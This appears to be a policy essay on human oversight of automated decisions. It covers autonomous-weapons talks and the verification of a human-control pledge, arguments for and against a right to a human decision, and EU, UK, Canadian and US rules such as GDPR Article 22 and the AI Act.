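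At the conference, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other countries continued informally to get around its veto. At 4:30 on Saturday morning they announced a compromise, under which the experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and decide at the end whether to recommend a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty had softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

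*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a statement by the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calling the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the result. The Swiss have a point, since the old mandate did not extend to drafting the instrument. But the same governments will still have a veto in 2028.

Most members could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997 when the CCW did not go far enough. More than 160 states joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave it. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks out of the CCW.

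In the same week that Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions, American diplomats at the Geneva conference were asking for optional guidelines. The two positions are compatible, because a general promise about major operations leaves the Pentagon far more freedom than a treaty on every autonomous weapon. They suggest that Washington was willing to make the promise partly because it left that freedom intact.

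### What a promise cannot secure

A government can keep a vaguely worded promise without changing what its forces do. Bessent's version requires a human to be "involved", which could mean an officer who examines each target or one who switched the system on a week earlier. "Major" is just as vague, because neither government has said how large an operation must be to count as major.

A commitment to human control would be hard to verify, however well it was worded. American inspectors at Votkinsk could check large missiles as they left the factory. But a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look identical to one that does not, because the difference can be a software setting. An inspector who saw the approval screen could not know whether the army would later disable it. Armies also have good reason to keep the code secret, since an enemy who studied it might learn how to deceive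 the weapon. Even with the code, an inspector could not easily predict what a system trained on data would do in a new place.

A state might also keep its promise in form only, by making reviews too short to matter. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that rate, a single officer could approve all 37,000 people reportedly marked by the system in about 206 hours. The Israeli army disputed the account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders could not settle the disagreement, which concerned the kind of human involvement that Trump and Xi are said to have endorsed.

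Careful review also takes time, and the delay can lose a battle. Suppose 40 attack drones arrive within one minute and an operator needs five seconds to approve each defensive shot. Even if every shot hits, the operator can stop only 12, and 28 get through. An automatic gun might stop them all. Jamming in Ukraine also favors automation, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot is useless unless it can find the target by itself. Each side may prefer a war in which people approve every shot, but neither wants to be the only one that waits for approval. So even a government that means to keep its promise has a reason to build an automatic mode and have it ready.

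### Why an unverifiable promise may still help

The pressure to cheat varies with the decision being automated. A government that secretly let its drones fire without approval could win battles against one that did not, but secretly letting a computer launch its nuclear missiles would gain it much less and risk its own destruction through a software fault. The United States also has submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack, so it would lose little by keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches even if China were lying. A public promise can be useful without inspectors when neither side would gain much by breaking it. It shows each government that the other sees the same danger, and weakens the argument that one must automate because the other already has.

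The history of unverified agreements supports this distinction. In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promised to give up germ weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then ran the largest secret germ weapons programme in the world. Also in 1972, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop their ships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. That agreement had no inspectors either, but it worked fairly well because each crew could see what the other was doing and officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. A promise about nuclear launch resembles the naval agreement in that both sides want to avoid an accident, but differs in that neither can see whether the other is keeping it. A promise about battlefield drones looks more like the one about germ weapons.

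A promise can also change what happens inside a government. A military lawyer who thinks a weapon leaves its operator too little time can cite the president's commitment. Engineers can include human approval in the specifications from the start, and legislators can ask the defence minister how the forces are carrying out the promise. This works best in countries where officers may object and legislatures can demand answers, so a promise offers more reassurance about the Pentagon than about China's armed forces.

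Governments could use such a promise to avoid a stronger one. Russia already tells the UN that human control is important and that every state should decide for itself how to exercise it. But Russia opposed binding rules long before Shenzhen, so withdrawing the promise would probably not have produced a treaty.

Trump and Xi could make their understanding more useful without disclosing source code. They could publish the same sentence in English and Chinese, say which operations it covers, and use the September channel to explain any strike that appears to break it. Their forces could keep sealed records of what an operator saw and how long the review took, and release them after a disputed attack. A government could still forge the records, but it would have to deceive its own investigators as well as the other side.

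## Why a person should, or should not, decide

Governments often promise to keep a person involved in a decision, whether about a missile or a benefit claim, but they seldom say what the person is there to do. According to *The right to human decision* (2026), the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed some right to have a person review important automated decisions and have the final say. There are at least five reasons to want this, and they call for different arrangements. A person may correct the system's errors, treat an unusual case on its merits, show respect for whoever is being judged, give reasons that the losing party can contest, or take responsibility for the outcome.

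Ana loses her job and applies online for a benefit that is open only to people with less than $5,000 in savings. Her bank account holds $9,000, but $7,000 of that belongs to her tenants' association. She is its treasurer and is keeping the money while the association changes banks. The law counts only a claimant's own money, so Ana has $2,000 and qualifies. But the form has a box for the total in all her accounts and nowhere to state whose money it is. A program compares $9,000 with $5,000 and refuses the claim.

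Involving a person in the decision would not have helped by itself, because a caseworker who saw only the completed form would have refused the claim too.

### Nine roles for a person in the loop

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what the person is for. They list nine possible roles. The last column below adds what someone would need to perform each one.

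| Role | Purpose | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, or adjust the result to the circumstances | Facts the system lacks, time, and power to override |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Practice and enough warning |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Knowledge of why the system produced its result |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Time to listen |
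| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Real power over the result |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | Only to be there |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Only to be slower than a machine |
| Warm body | Keep a human job | Only to be employed |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Patience and knowledge of the system |

Several of these roles serve purposes other than improving decisions. A regulator might require a person to approve each trade on a stock exchange to slow trading down. Unions want laws that require human involvement, partly to protect jobs, as Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) describes. One such law, passed in Washington State this year, requires physicians to review certain algorithmic decisions. That review may well protect patients too, but a law meant only to save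 jobs would succeed even if the physicians never changed a decision.

Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now in the loop are mainly stand-ins. They also warn against what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weakness and expect to get the best of both. The combination has its own faults, because automation changes the person's job, often into one that people do badly, such as watching a screen for rare mistakes.

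### Facts that the form leaves out

Anthropic invoked due process, the right to notice and a chance to reply, against the Pentagon. The same right protects people whose benefits the government wants to cut. Citron (2008) argues in *Technological Due Process* that automated benefit systems were undermining both notice and the chance to reply. Some systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, so claimants could not tell what to dispute. Officials who held hearings were prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. Programmers also accidentally changed the law when they translated it into code, creating policy the public had never seen or debated. By 2007, they had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system.

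Citron proposes that agencies automate rules and leave standards to people. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, fixes the outcome in advance, so software can apply it consistently. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, requires judgment. She would also leave to people any policy that lets claimants plead extenuating circumstances a programmer cannot anticipate. For automated decisions, she wants audit trails that record every fact and rule the system used, and training that teaches hearing officers that computers make mistakes.

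Her test is sensible, but it would not have helped Ana. The $5,000 limit is as clear a rule as a speed limit, and the program applied it correctly, but to the wrong amount. Even when a rule is clear, someone has to establish the facts. An audit trail would help Ana more, because it would show that the program had counted $9,000 as hers. But it could not show a later reviewer what Ana had been unable to enter, a problem Citron recognises in systems that offer a fixed set of answers.

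Reuben Binns makes a more general argument in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), based on *individual justice*, which means judging each case on its own merits and not by generalising from earlier ones. An algorithm cannot do this because it has to treat any two people with the same recorded data alike. Recording more data would reduce the problem but not remove it, because somebody will always have a relevant fact that was not recorded. If individual justice matters, a person has to be able to look beyond the data. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly contrasts predictions drawn from whole populations with the law's traditional effort to form a close picture of one individual.

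People generalise too. An experienced caseworker who reads "$9,000" will think of earlier claimants who had $9,000 and owned it. But the caseworker can notice that Ana's story doesn't fit and ask about it, while a program can respond only to the kinds of information its designers provided for.

Binns accepts that individual justice can also conflict with consistency. Courts sometimes put individual justice first. *Consistency in Administrative Law* discusses the English case of Hickey, who was due compensation for wrongful imprisonment. The assessor made deductions that departed from an earlier assessor's approach. Hickey appealed and lost, because the assessor had to award what he thought fair in this case, whatever his predecessor had done. Judging a case on its merits can therefore leave someone worse off than a rigid rule would.

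Binns's argument also depends on the law, since it supports human judgment only where officials have some discretion. Suppose that all $9,000 was Ana's, but she needed it the following week for her mother's funeral. A caseworker might sympathise, but if the law had no exception for funerals, the caseworker would have to refuse her as the program did.

### Rule by algorithm

The philosopher John Danaher is less concerned with single cases than with what happens to a state that relies on algorithms for many of its decisions. He calls such a system an *algocracy*, and his argument resembles an older one against giving power to whichever citizens know best. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues as follows:

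1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so books may end up beside kitchen appliances. This wastes less room, and the workers know roughly why the warehouse is arranged that way, but they could not find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public administration could come to depend on software in the same way as governments adopt one useful system after another. Because the state can coerce citizens, he thinks they should be able to examine the factors it uses against them, not just know a system's general purpose. That is difficult because secrecy laws protect many systems, machine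 learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and each new program runs on top of many older ones.

The first premise sets a high standard that governments run by people often fail to meet. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observes that an untrained defendant may find the criminal courts about as baffling as an algorithm. The second premise is true of only some systems. Anyone can understand the program that refused Ana, and its reasoning could easily be printed in one sentence. If a machine-learning model had instead given her a high fraud score based on hundreds of factors, Danaher's worry would fully apply.

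But in that case a caseworker who had to approve the score would understand it no better than Ana did. The argument is therefore a better reason to keep incomprehensible models out of public decisions than to have a person approve their results. Danaher does not want to abandon algorithms, since they can find tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss and may be less prejudiced than officials. He doubts that human review or any other single remedy would be enough, though a combination might be.

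### The case against a right to a human decision

People make inconsistent decisions. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the sentencing guidelines, which worked much like a simple algorithm. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, cites research finding that differences between judges then roughly doubled. A defendant could get a sentence six months longer just for being assigned a harsh judge. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew.

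Human decisions are also slow. Nevada planned to have an AI tool draft rulings on disputed unemployment claims from hearing transcripts and evidence, and a human referee sign or revise each one. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Suppose 2,000 people are waiting and ten referees each spend 30 hours a week on rulings. The last claimant would wait 20 weeks at three hours a case, but less than three working days at five minutes. For someone who cannot pay the rent, that difference may matter more than a slightly better ruling. However, if the five minutes include the referee's review, the referee can hardly read the transcript, and the plan would save time by removing most of the attention that makes a human decision worth having.

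Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it odd that lawmakers insist more on human involvement as the stakes rise, although automation has worked well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. People are not always better judges just because a decision is important. Huq recounts that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that predicted which water pipes were defective. The people who took over the decision found far fewer defective pipes.

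Huq considers the strongest example on the other side, the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She got justice only when one conscientious employee looked into it. He thinks such stories mislead because they show the errors that review removes but not the ones it adds. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. If reviewers correct 40 of the wrong refusals but also overturn 60 of the 950 right ones, the number of errors rises from 50 to 70. In practice, not everyone appeals, and those who do may be the better educated or more confident claimants rather than the ones with the best cases.

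This is a good argument against assuming that review improves accuracy, and the evidence on real overseers gives it some support. But the two kinds of error are not equally bad. In the example, review reduces the number of people who wrongly go without money from 50 to 10 but causes 60 undeserved payments, and a government could reasonably prefer that result. Huq replies that undeserved payments use up money that needy people could have had. That is true if the budget is fixed, but it does not make the two errors equally bad.

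He also denies that a human decision is always more respectful. A claimant may have to expose her failings to a hurried stranger who dislikes her, and some people would rather deal with a machine that cannot look down on them. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, answer that human flaws are not enough to justify letting machines decide, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Both can be right, since a rushed interview may be humiliating and a claimant whom nobody will listen to also has good reason to feel insulted.

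Huq's other main argument is that additional facts are often irrelevant. When the law fixes in advance which facts count, a claimant gains nothing by telling a person about others. If a program leaves out a fact that does count, the agency should improve the program for everyone instead of correcting one case at a time. He suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, such a decision would come from a system that used sound data and met the industry's usual standards. He accepts that machines are unsuitable where there is too little data or a decision has an ethical element.

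Ana's claim is a problem for this view because the law treats the fact she wants to mention as relevant, but the form left it out. Huq is right that the agency should fix the form, but it may not know the form is faulty until someone like Ana complains, and she needs the money before the next version comes out.

Huq's best evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, while Ana's claim depends on a present fact. An example he borrows from philosophy helps explain why this difference matters. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone in another room who knows this and someone looking at the screen may both believe it is blue, but only the second person would notice if it were red. Huq concedes that evidence like the second person's matters when the state assigns blame for the past. It arguably matters for Ana too. Most people with $9,000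 in the bank own it, but the association's accounts would show who owns this $9,000.

Because of advances in AI since 2020, the lack of a box on a form is no longer a sufficient reason to give such questions to a person. An agency can now use a language model to ask Ana whose money it is, read her answer and examine the association's accounts. The model might still accept a forged document or reject a genuine one, as a caseworker might.

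### The same error everywhere

A program treats claimants alike when their records are alike, even if the people are very different. Ana's record matches that of a claimant with $9,000 of her own, so the program treats their claims the same way. This weakens the usual argument for automation, that it treats like cases alike.

A program also repeats its mistakes. If 100 caseworkers decide 100,000 claims and get 5% wrong for unrelated reasons, 5,000 people suffer, but many could apply again and get a better result from someone else. If one program decides the same claims and gets 2% wrong, only 2,000 people suffer, but they may all be treasurers or carers who hold other people's money, and every office will refuse them every time. The program is then worse for that group, even though it makes fewer mistakes overall.

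Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MIDAS, that flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked. If they did not answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no person involved at any stage. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93% of these fraud findings were wrong. The state reversed about 44,000 cases and agreed to have a person take part in every fraud determination. Among the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong. That rate is much lower, though the two groups of cases may have differed, and it is still far too high for an accusation of fraud.

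Defenders of automation can answer that a shared error is easier to repair. One change to the program protects every later claimant, whereas retraining 100 caseworkers is slow and may not work. This is correct, but the agency has to find the error first. The repetition of errors is therefore mainly a reason to test systems before use and audit them afterwards. It supports individual review mostly because complaints are one way agencies discover errors.

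### When a person should look at Ana's claim

The strongest reason to involve a person before the decision is to judge Ana's unusual case on its merits. If her rent is due in three weeks and an appeal takes 20 weeks, she may lose her home even if she wins. The agency could involve caseworkers only in claims the program is about to refuse. It could write to those claimants, state the figure it relied on, and let them speak to someone who can accept new evidence. If the agency paid claimants while their appeals were pending, there would be much less reason to involve a person before the decision.

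Respect is also a reason to offer Ana a conversation before any refusal, because being heard means less afterwards. But it doesn't justify forcing a conversation on claimants who would rather deal with a machine.

Ordinary mistakes, such as reading $900 as $9,000, can mostly wait for an appeal if appeals are quick. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) suggests involving people only at that stage, much as higher courts step in on appeal. Giving Ana reasons she can contest also requires an appeal, but a person doesn't need to write the first notice, because a program can state that it refused her for having more than $5,000. A person becomes important when she replies that the money isn't hers, because somebody has to answer her argument and be able to change the result. That person should not start by assuming that the program was right.

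The agency has to repair the form through testing and audits, because neither a caseworker's approval nor an appeal would fix it. The agency should then look for earlier claimants whom the form wrongly excluded. It can also keep someone responsible without involving a person in each decision. The official who chose the program and can change or withdraw it should be responsible. A caseworker who approves hundreds of refusals a day has no such power, and signing them would only make the caseworker easy to blame.

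If the program had approved Ana's claim, none of the five reasons would have required a person to look at it before she was paid. The agency could check a sample of approvals later for mistakes and fraud, and its caseworkers would have more time for the people it was about to refuse.

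## What the law requires of human oversight

Laws on automated decisions mostly specify which decisions need a person, what powers that person must have, and what someone can demand after an unfavourable result. The European Union has the most detailed rules, set out in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, whose rules on human oversight do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

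An invented loan application illustrates how these laws would apply. Lena, a nurse in Germany, applies on a bank's website to borrow €12,000 for a car. A credit agency uses her payment record to calculate a score of 62 out of 100, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 70. A bank employee opens each case, sees the score and clicks to confirm the refusal. Lena's score is low mainly because a phone company wrongly reported that she had not paid a bill.

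### The loan under Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR keeps the 1995 directive's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The bank's employee sees one number and may not approve a loan if it is below 70, so the refusal is almost certainly solely automated, though the bank could argue that its employee made the decision. The same refusal would fall outside Article 22 if the employee had studied Lena's finances and been free to approve the loan.

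The effect on Lena is clearly serious enough, since the GDPR's own introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The refusal is therefore unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The automated decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
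- The person has explicitly consented.

The bank would probably rely on the contract exception. The 2018 guidelines interpret "necessary" strictly, so a bank cannot use this exception if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. A bank that receives 50,000 applications a day has a much better case than one that receives 50 and has ten loan officers available to review them. Consent is a weak alternative because Lena must be free to withhold it, and she is hardly free if the bank will not consider her application without it.

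Even if the contract or consent exception applies, the bank must let Lena obtain human intervention, explain her point of view and contest the decision. She could send proof that she had paid the phone bill, and the bank would normally have a month to respond. The reviewer should consider her proof and have the power to approve the loan, but may still refuse the loan for a good reason. If the bank relied on a national law instead, that law would have to set out the safeguards.

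A newer EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, avoids much of the argument about the word "solely". It lets borrowers demand an explanation and a human review whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee made the final decision. This is simpler for a refused borrower to use than Article 22, but it does not cover automated refusals of a job or a flat.

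### When the score is the decision

Before December 2023, a credit agency could say that it only supplied information and that the bank decided. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, told this to a woman known in court as OQ, who could not get a loan after a negative SCHUFA report. When OQ asked what data it held about her and how it had used them, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ sued. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

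The Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, for three reasons. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a probability. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant. And if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to give her a useful explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA, the scoring company, had produced the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her.

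The agency's score is therefore an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never objects. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German law on credit scoring provided an exception, though it expressed serious doubts.

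Lena can now make claims against the agency as well as the bank, and the agency cannot escape Article 22 just because the bank hires more attentive staff. But the ruling does not define how much reliance is "strong". If the bank refused 97 of every 100 applicants with scores below 70, a court would surely find that it drew strongly on the score. If its officers found other evidence and approved 45 of those 100 applicants, the agency would have a reasonable defence. The agency's duties depend on how its customers behave, which it may not know and cannot control.

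### What an explanation must contain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and she spent years trying to get it.

The Court of Justice explained in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that such information must describe the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed their result.

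Lena's agency might write: "The unpaid phone bill lowered your score by 13 points. Without it, your score would have been 75." She would then know what to dispute, and that the bank would have lent to her if the record had been correct. This kind of explanation is useful to someone whose data are wrong. It is less useful to someone who thinks the scoring method is unfair, because the agency can choose which changes to describe. The agency might mention the phone bill but not the points Lena lost for her postcode.

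An agency that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know. National law cannot set a rule that always protects the secret.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 protects people after they show that a decision was solely automated. The AI Act instead requires human oversight of any *high-risk* system, including one that only advises an official. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, public benefits, hiring and many kinds of policing. Article 14 requires developers, which the Act calls "providers", to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The developer builds some of the oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 also lists five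 things the overseer must be able to do, to a degree that suits the risk. For a credit-scoring system, the developer and deployer might divide the work as follows.

| The overseer must be able to | The developer would | The bank would |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly | State its tested accuracy and weak points, such as applicants with short credit histories | Train loan officers and watch for unusual runs of refusals |
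| Stay aware of automation bias | Warn about over-reliance and avoid a display that encourages it | Give officers time to question a score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Show which data affected the score most | Check that officers understand what they see |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Provide a way to record a different decision | Let officers use it without fear of reprimand |
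| Intervene or stop the system safely | Build a stop button or a similar procedure | Decide who may use it and how loans continue afterwards |

The clause on automation bias is unusually direct for a law, but it requires only awareness of the bias, so an officer could comply and still follow the score every time.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each reviewer misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 4%. But if they look at the same blurred photograph, they may well make the same mistakes, and the second check may add very little. The rule does not apply to police, border, migration and asylum authorities where two checks would be disproportionate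 under EU or national law, although a false match by one of these authorities can lead to someone's detention.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties:

- It must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents.
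- It must keep the system's logs for at least six months.
- It must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring, must also assess how the system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe how human oversight will work. The developer must give the deployer a tested and documented system with usable instructions. Lena's bank is at fault if the system has a good override screen but the bank forbids its officers to use it, while the developer is more likely at fault if the system never shows why it gave a score.

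Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most high-risk uses when the decision seriously affects the person, including when an official made the decision with the system's help. Lena would send her request to the deployer, who often knows less about the model than the developer does. The article does not give her a right to a new decision.

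The AI Act may also leave a gap similar to the one the SCHUFA ruling closed. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a system's output. If Lena's bank only buys a score from the agency, which runs the AI system, the bank can argue that it is not a deployer, and the agency can argue that it did not decide on the loan. A court might well reject this division of responsibility, as the Court of Justice did under the GDPR, but no court has yet had to decide.

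### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties for systems like Lena's were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Duties for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) summarises.

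The European Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025 as part of a larger package on digital law. According to a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission wanted to reduce administrative burdens and make the EU more competitive in technology. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, explains that the delay was also partly caused by problems with the technical standards that companies can follow to show they comply. Without those standards, a developer might spend a lot of money on an override function that an inspector later found inadequate.

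Trade unions, consumer organisations and digital rights groups called the Commission's whole package the biggest step backwards for digital fundamental rights (quoted in Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The delay hurts people like Lena, who will wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. Article 86 depends on the same list of high-risk uses, so she probably cannot rely on it before then either.

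She may have to wait much longer. According to Orrick, systems that reach the market before the new date come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A scoring system that a developer sold in November 2027 and never substantially modified could stay outside the rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline applies to an agency that decides on benefits, but not to a private bank with an old system.

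The argument about standards is fairly good for duties such as testing a model's accuracy, where developers need to know which measurements an inspector will accept. It is much weaker for Article 26, because a bank does not need a technical standard to train its loan officers or let them overrule a score. Legislators could have kept that duty on the original timetable.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

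A second part of the Commission's package would change the GDPR, and EU legislators are still negotiating it. The Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a statement that such decisions are allowed in certain cases. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposal, which keeps the same three exceptions and gives "greater legal certainty" as the reason.

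One addition would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Lena's bank could use the contract exception even if it had ten loan officers free to make the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions and give companies much more discretion.

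The second objection is weaker than the first. A permission limited to three cases still forbids everything else, so the new wording might change few outcomes by itself. The Commission also kept the paragraph that entitles people to human intervention afterwards. But people can invoke a right more easily than a condition on someone else's permission, and courts tend to interpret exceptions to a right narrowly.

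The governments of the member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, resisted at first. Their February 2026 draft deleted the rewrite, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* reports with approval. In May the Council of the EU (2026) circulated another draft, which reopened Article 22 but began it with the old right and spelled out the right to human intervention. But its explanatory introduction still let a company automate a decision that a person could also take. A company with several equally effective automated methods would have to choose the least intrusive.

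The June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept that explanation. The governments therefore defended the form of the right but conceded much of the Commission's point about necessity. An explanatory passage is not binding in the way an article is, but judges use such passages to interpret the law, and a bank's lawyers would cite this one.

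The package would also affect explanations like the one CK won, because people get them by using their right to see their data. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse a request, or charge for it, if someone abused that right for purposes other than protecting their data. This might have covered a borrower who wanted evidence for a lawsuit against a bank. The Council's drafts protect such a borrower better, because they require the company to demonstrate an abusive intention. But their examples of abuse include a request intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a bank might try to apply that to anyone suing it.

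Uber drivers have used access requests in this way to defend their rights, according to Turki (2026) in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. Turki also reports a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal would weaken data protection for every worker in the EU. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment before it proposed the changes, so it has little evidence to counter that conclusion.

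The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl. Article 22 has attracted less attention than cookies and AI training, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the agreement but does not mention Article 22.

The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, which the Austrian campaign group noyb analysed in its *Ranking*. Negotiations between the two institutions can begin only after Parliament settles its position, so in December 2026 the original Article 22 is still the law.

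### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain has already gone further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 from February 2026. A company may now automate a significant decision without needing a contract, a special law or consent, unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as health information. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If Lena lived in Leeds, her bank could refuse her automatically, but it would have to offer her a human review.

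This change disadvantages refused applicants who do not know they can complain or have no time to. The British Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which puts into law what the EU has only in guidelines. But a minister can make regulations saying what counts as meaningful, so a future government could decide that it is enough for a person to glance at a decision and click to approve it.

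Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to federal departments and not to private banks. A department answers a questionnaire about a system that makes or supports administrative decisions, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels:

- Level I: little or no impact, which is brief and reversible
- Level II: moderate impact, likely to be short-term and reversible
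- Level III: high impact, which is lasting and difficult to reverse
- Level IV: very high impact, which is permanent

The system may decide without a person's direct involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It is sensible to require more human involvement when the potential harm is greater. However, the department assesses its own system, and it can avoid the cost of having people make the decisions if its answers place the system at Level II. The department must publish the assessment, which gives outsiders some chance to object.

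American federal agencies follow a White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. They must stop using a system that does not comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. People affected should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate". Because the memorandum is an instruction to agencies, the people affected can enforce very little of it in court.

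If an American bank refused Lena credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would entitle her to the main reasons for the refusal, whether a program or a person had made the decision, but not to a human review.

| Rule | Trigger | Human role | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Make the decision, unless an exception applies; then intervene on request | Comment, contest, complain to the data protection authority or sue |
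| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | AI system in a listed high-risk use | Oversee the system, with power to override and stop it | Explanation from the deployer, complaint to a regulator |
| UK: 2025 Act | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene on request; tighter limits for sensitive data | Information, comment, contest the result |
| Canada: Directive | Federal decision that a system makes or supports | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV | Explanation and existing routes of appeal |
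| US: M-25-21 | AI as a principal basis for a federal decision that significantly affects rights or safety | Trained staff oversee the system and can intervene | Human review and appeal, when appropriate |

### No test of whether the person helps

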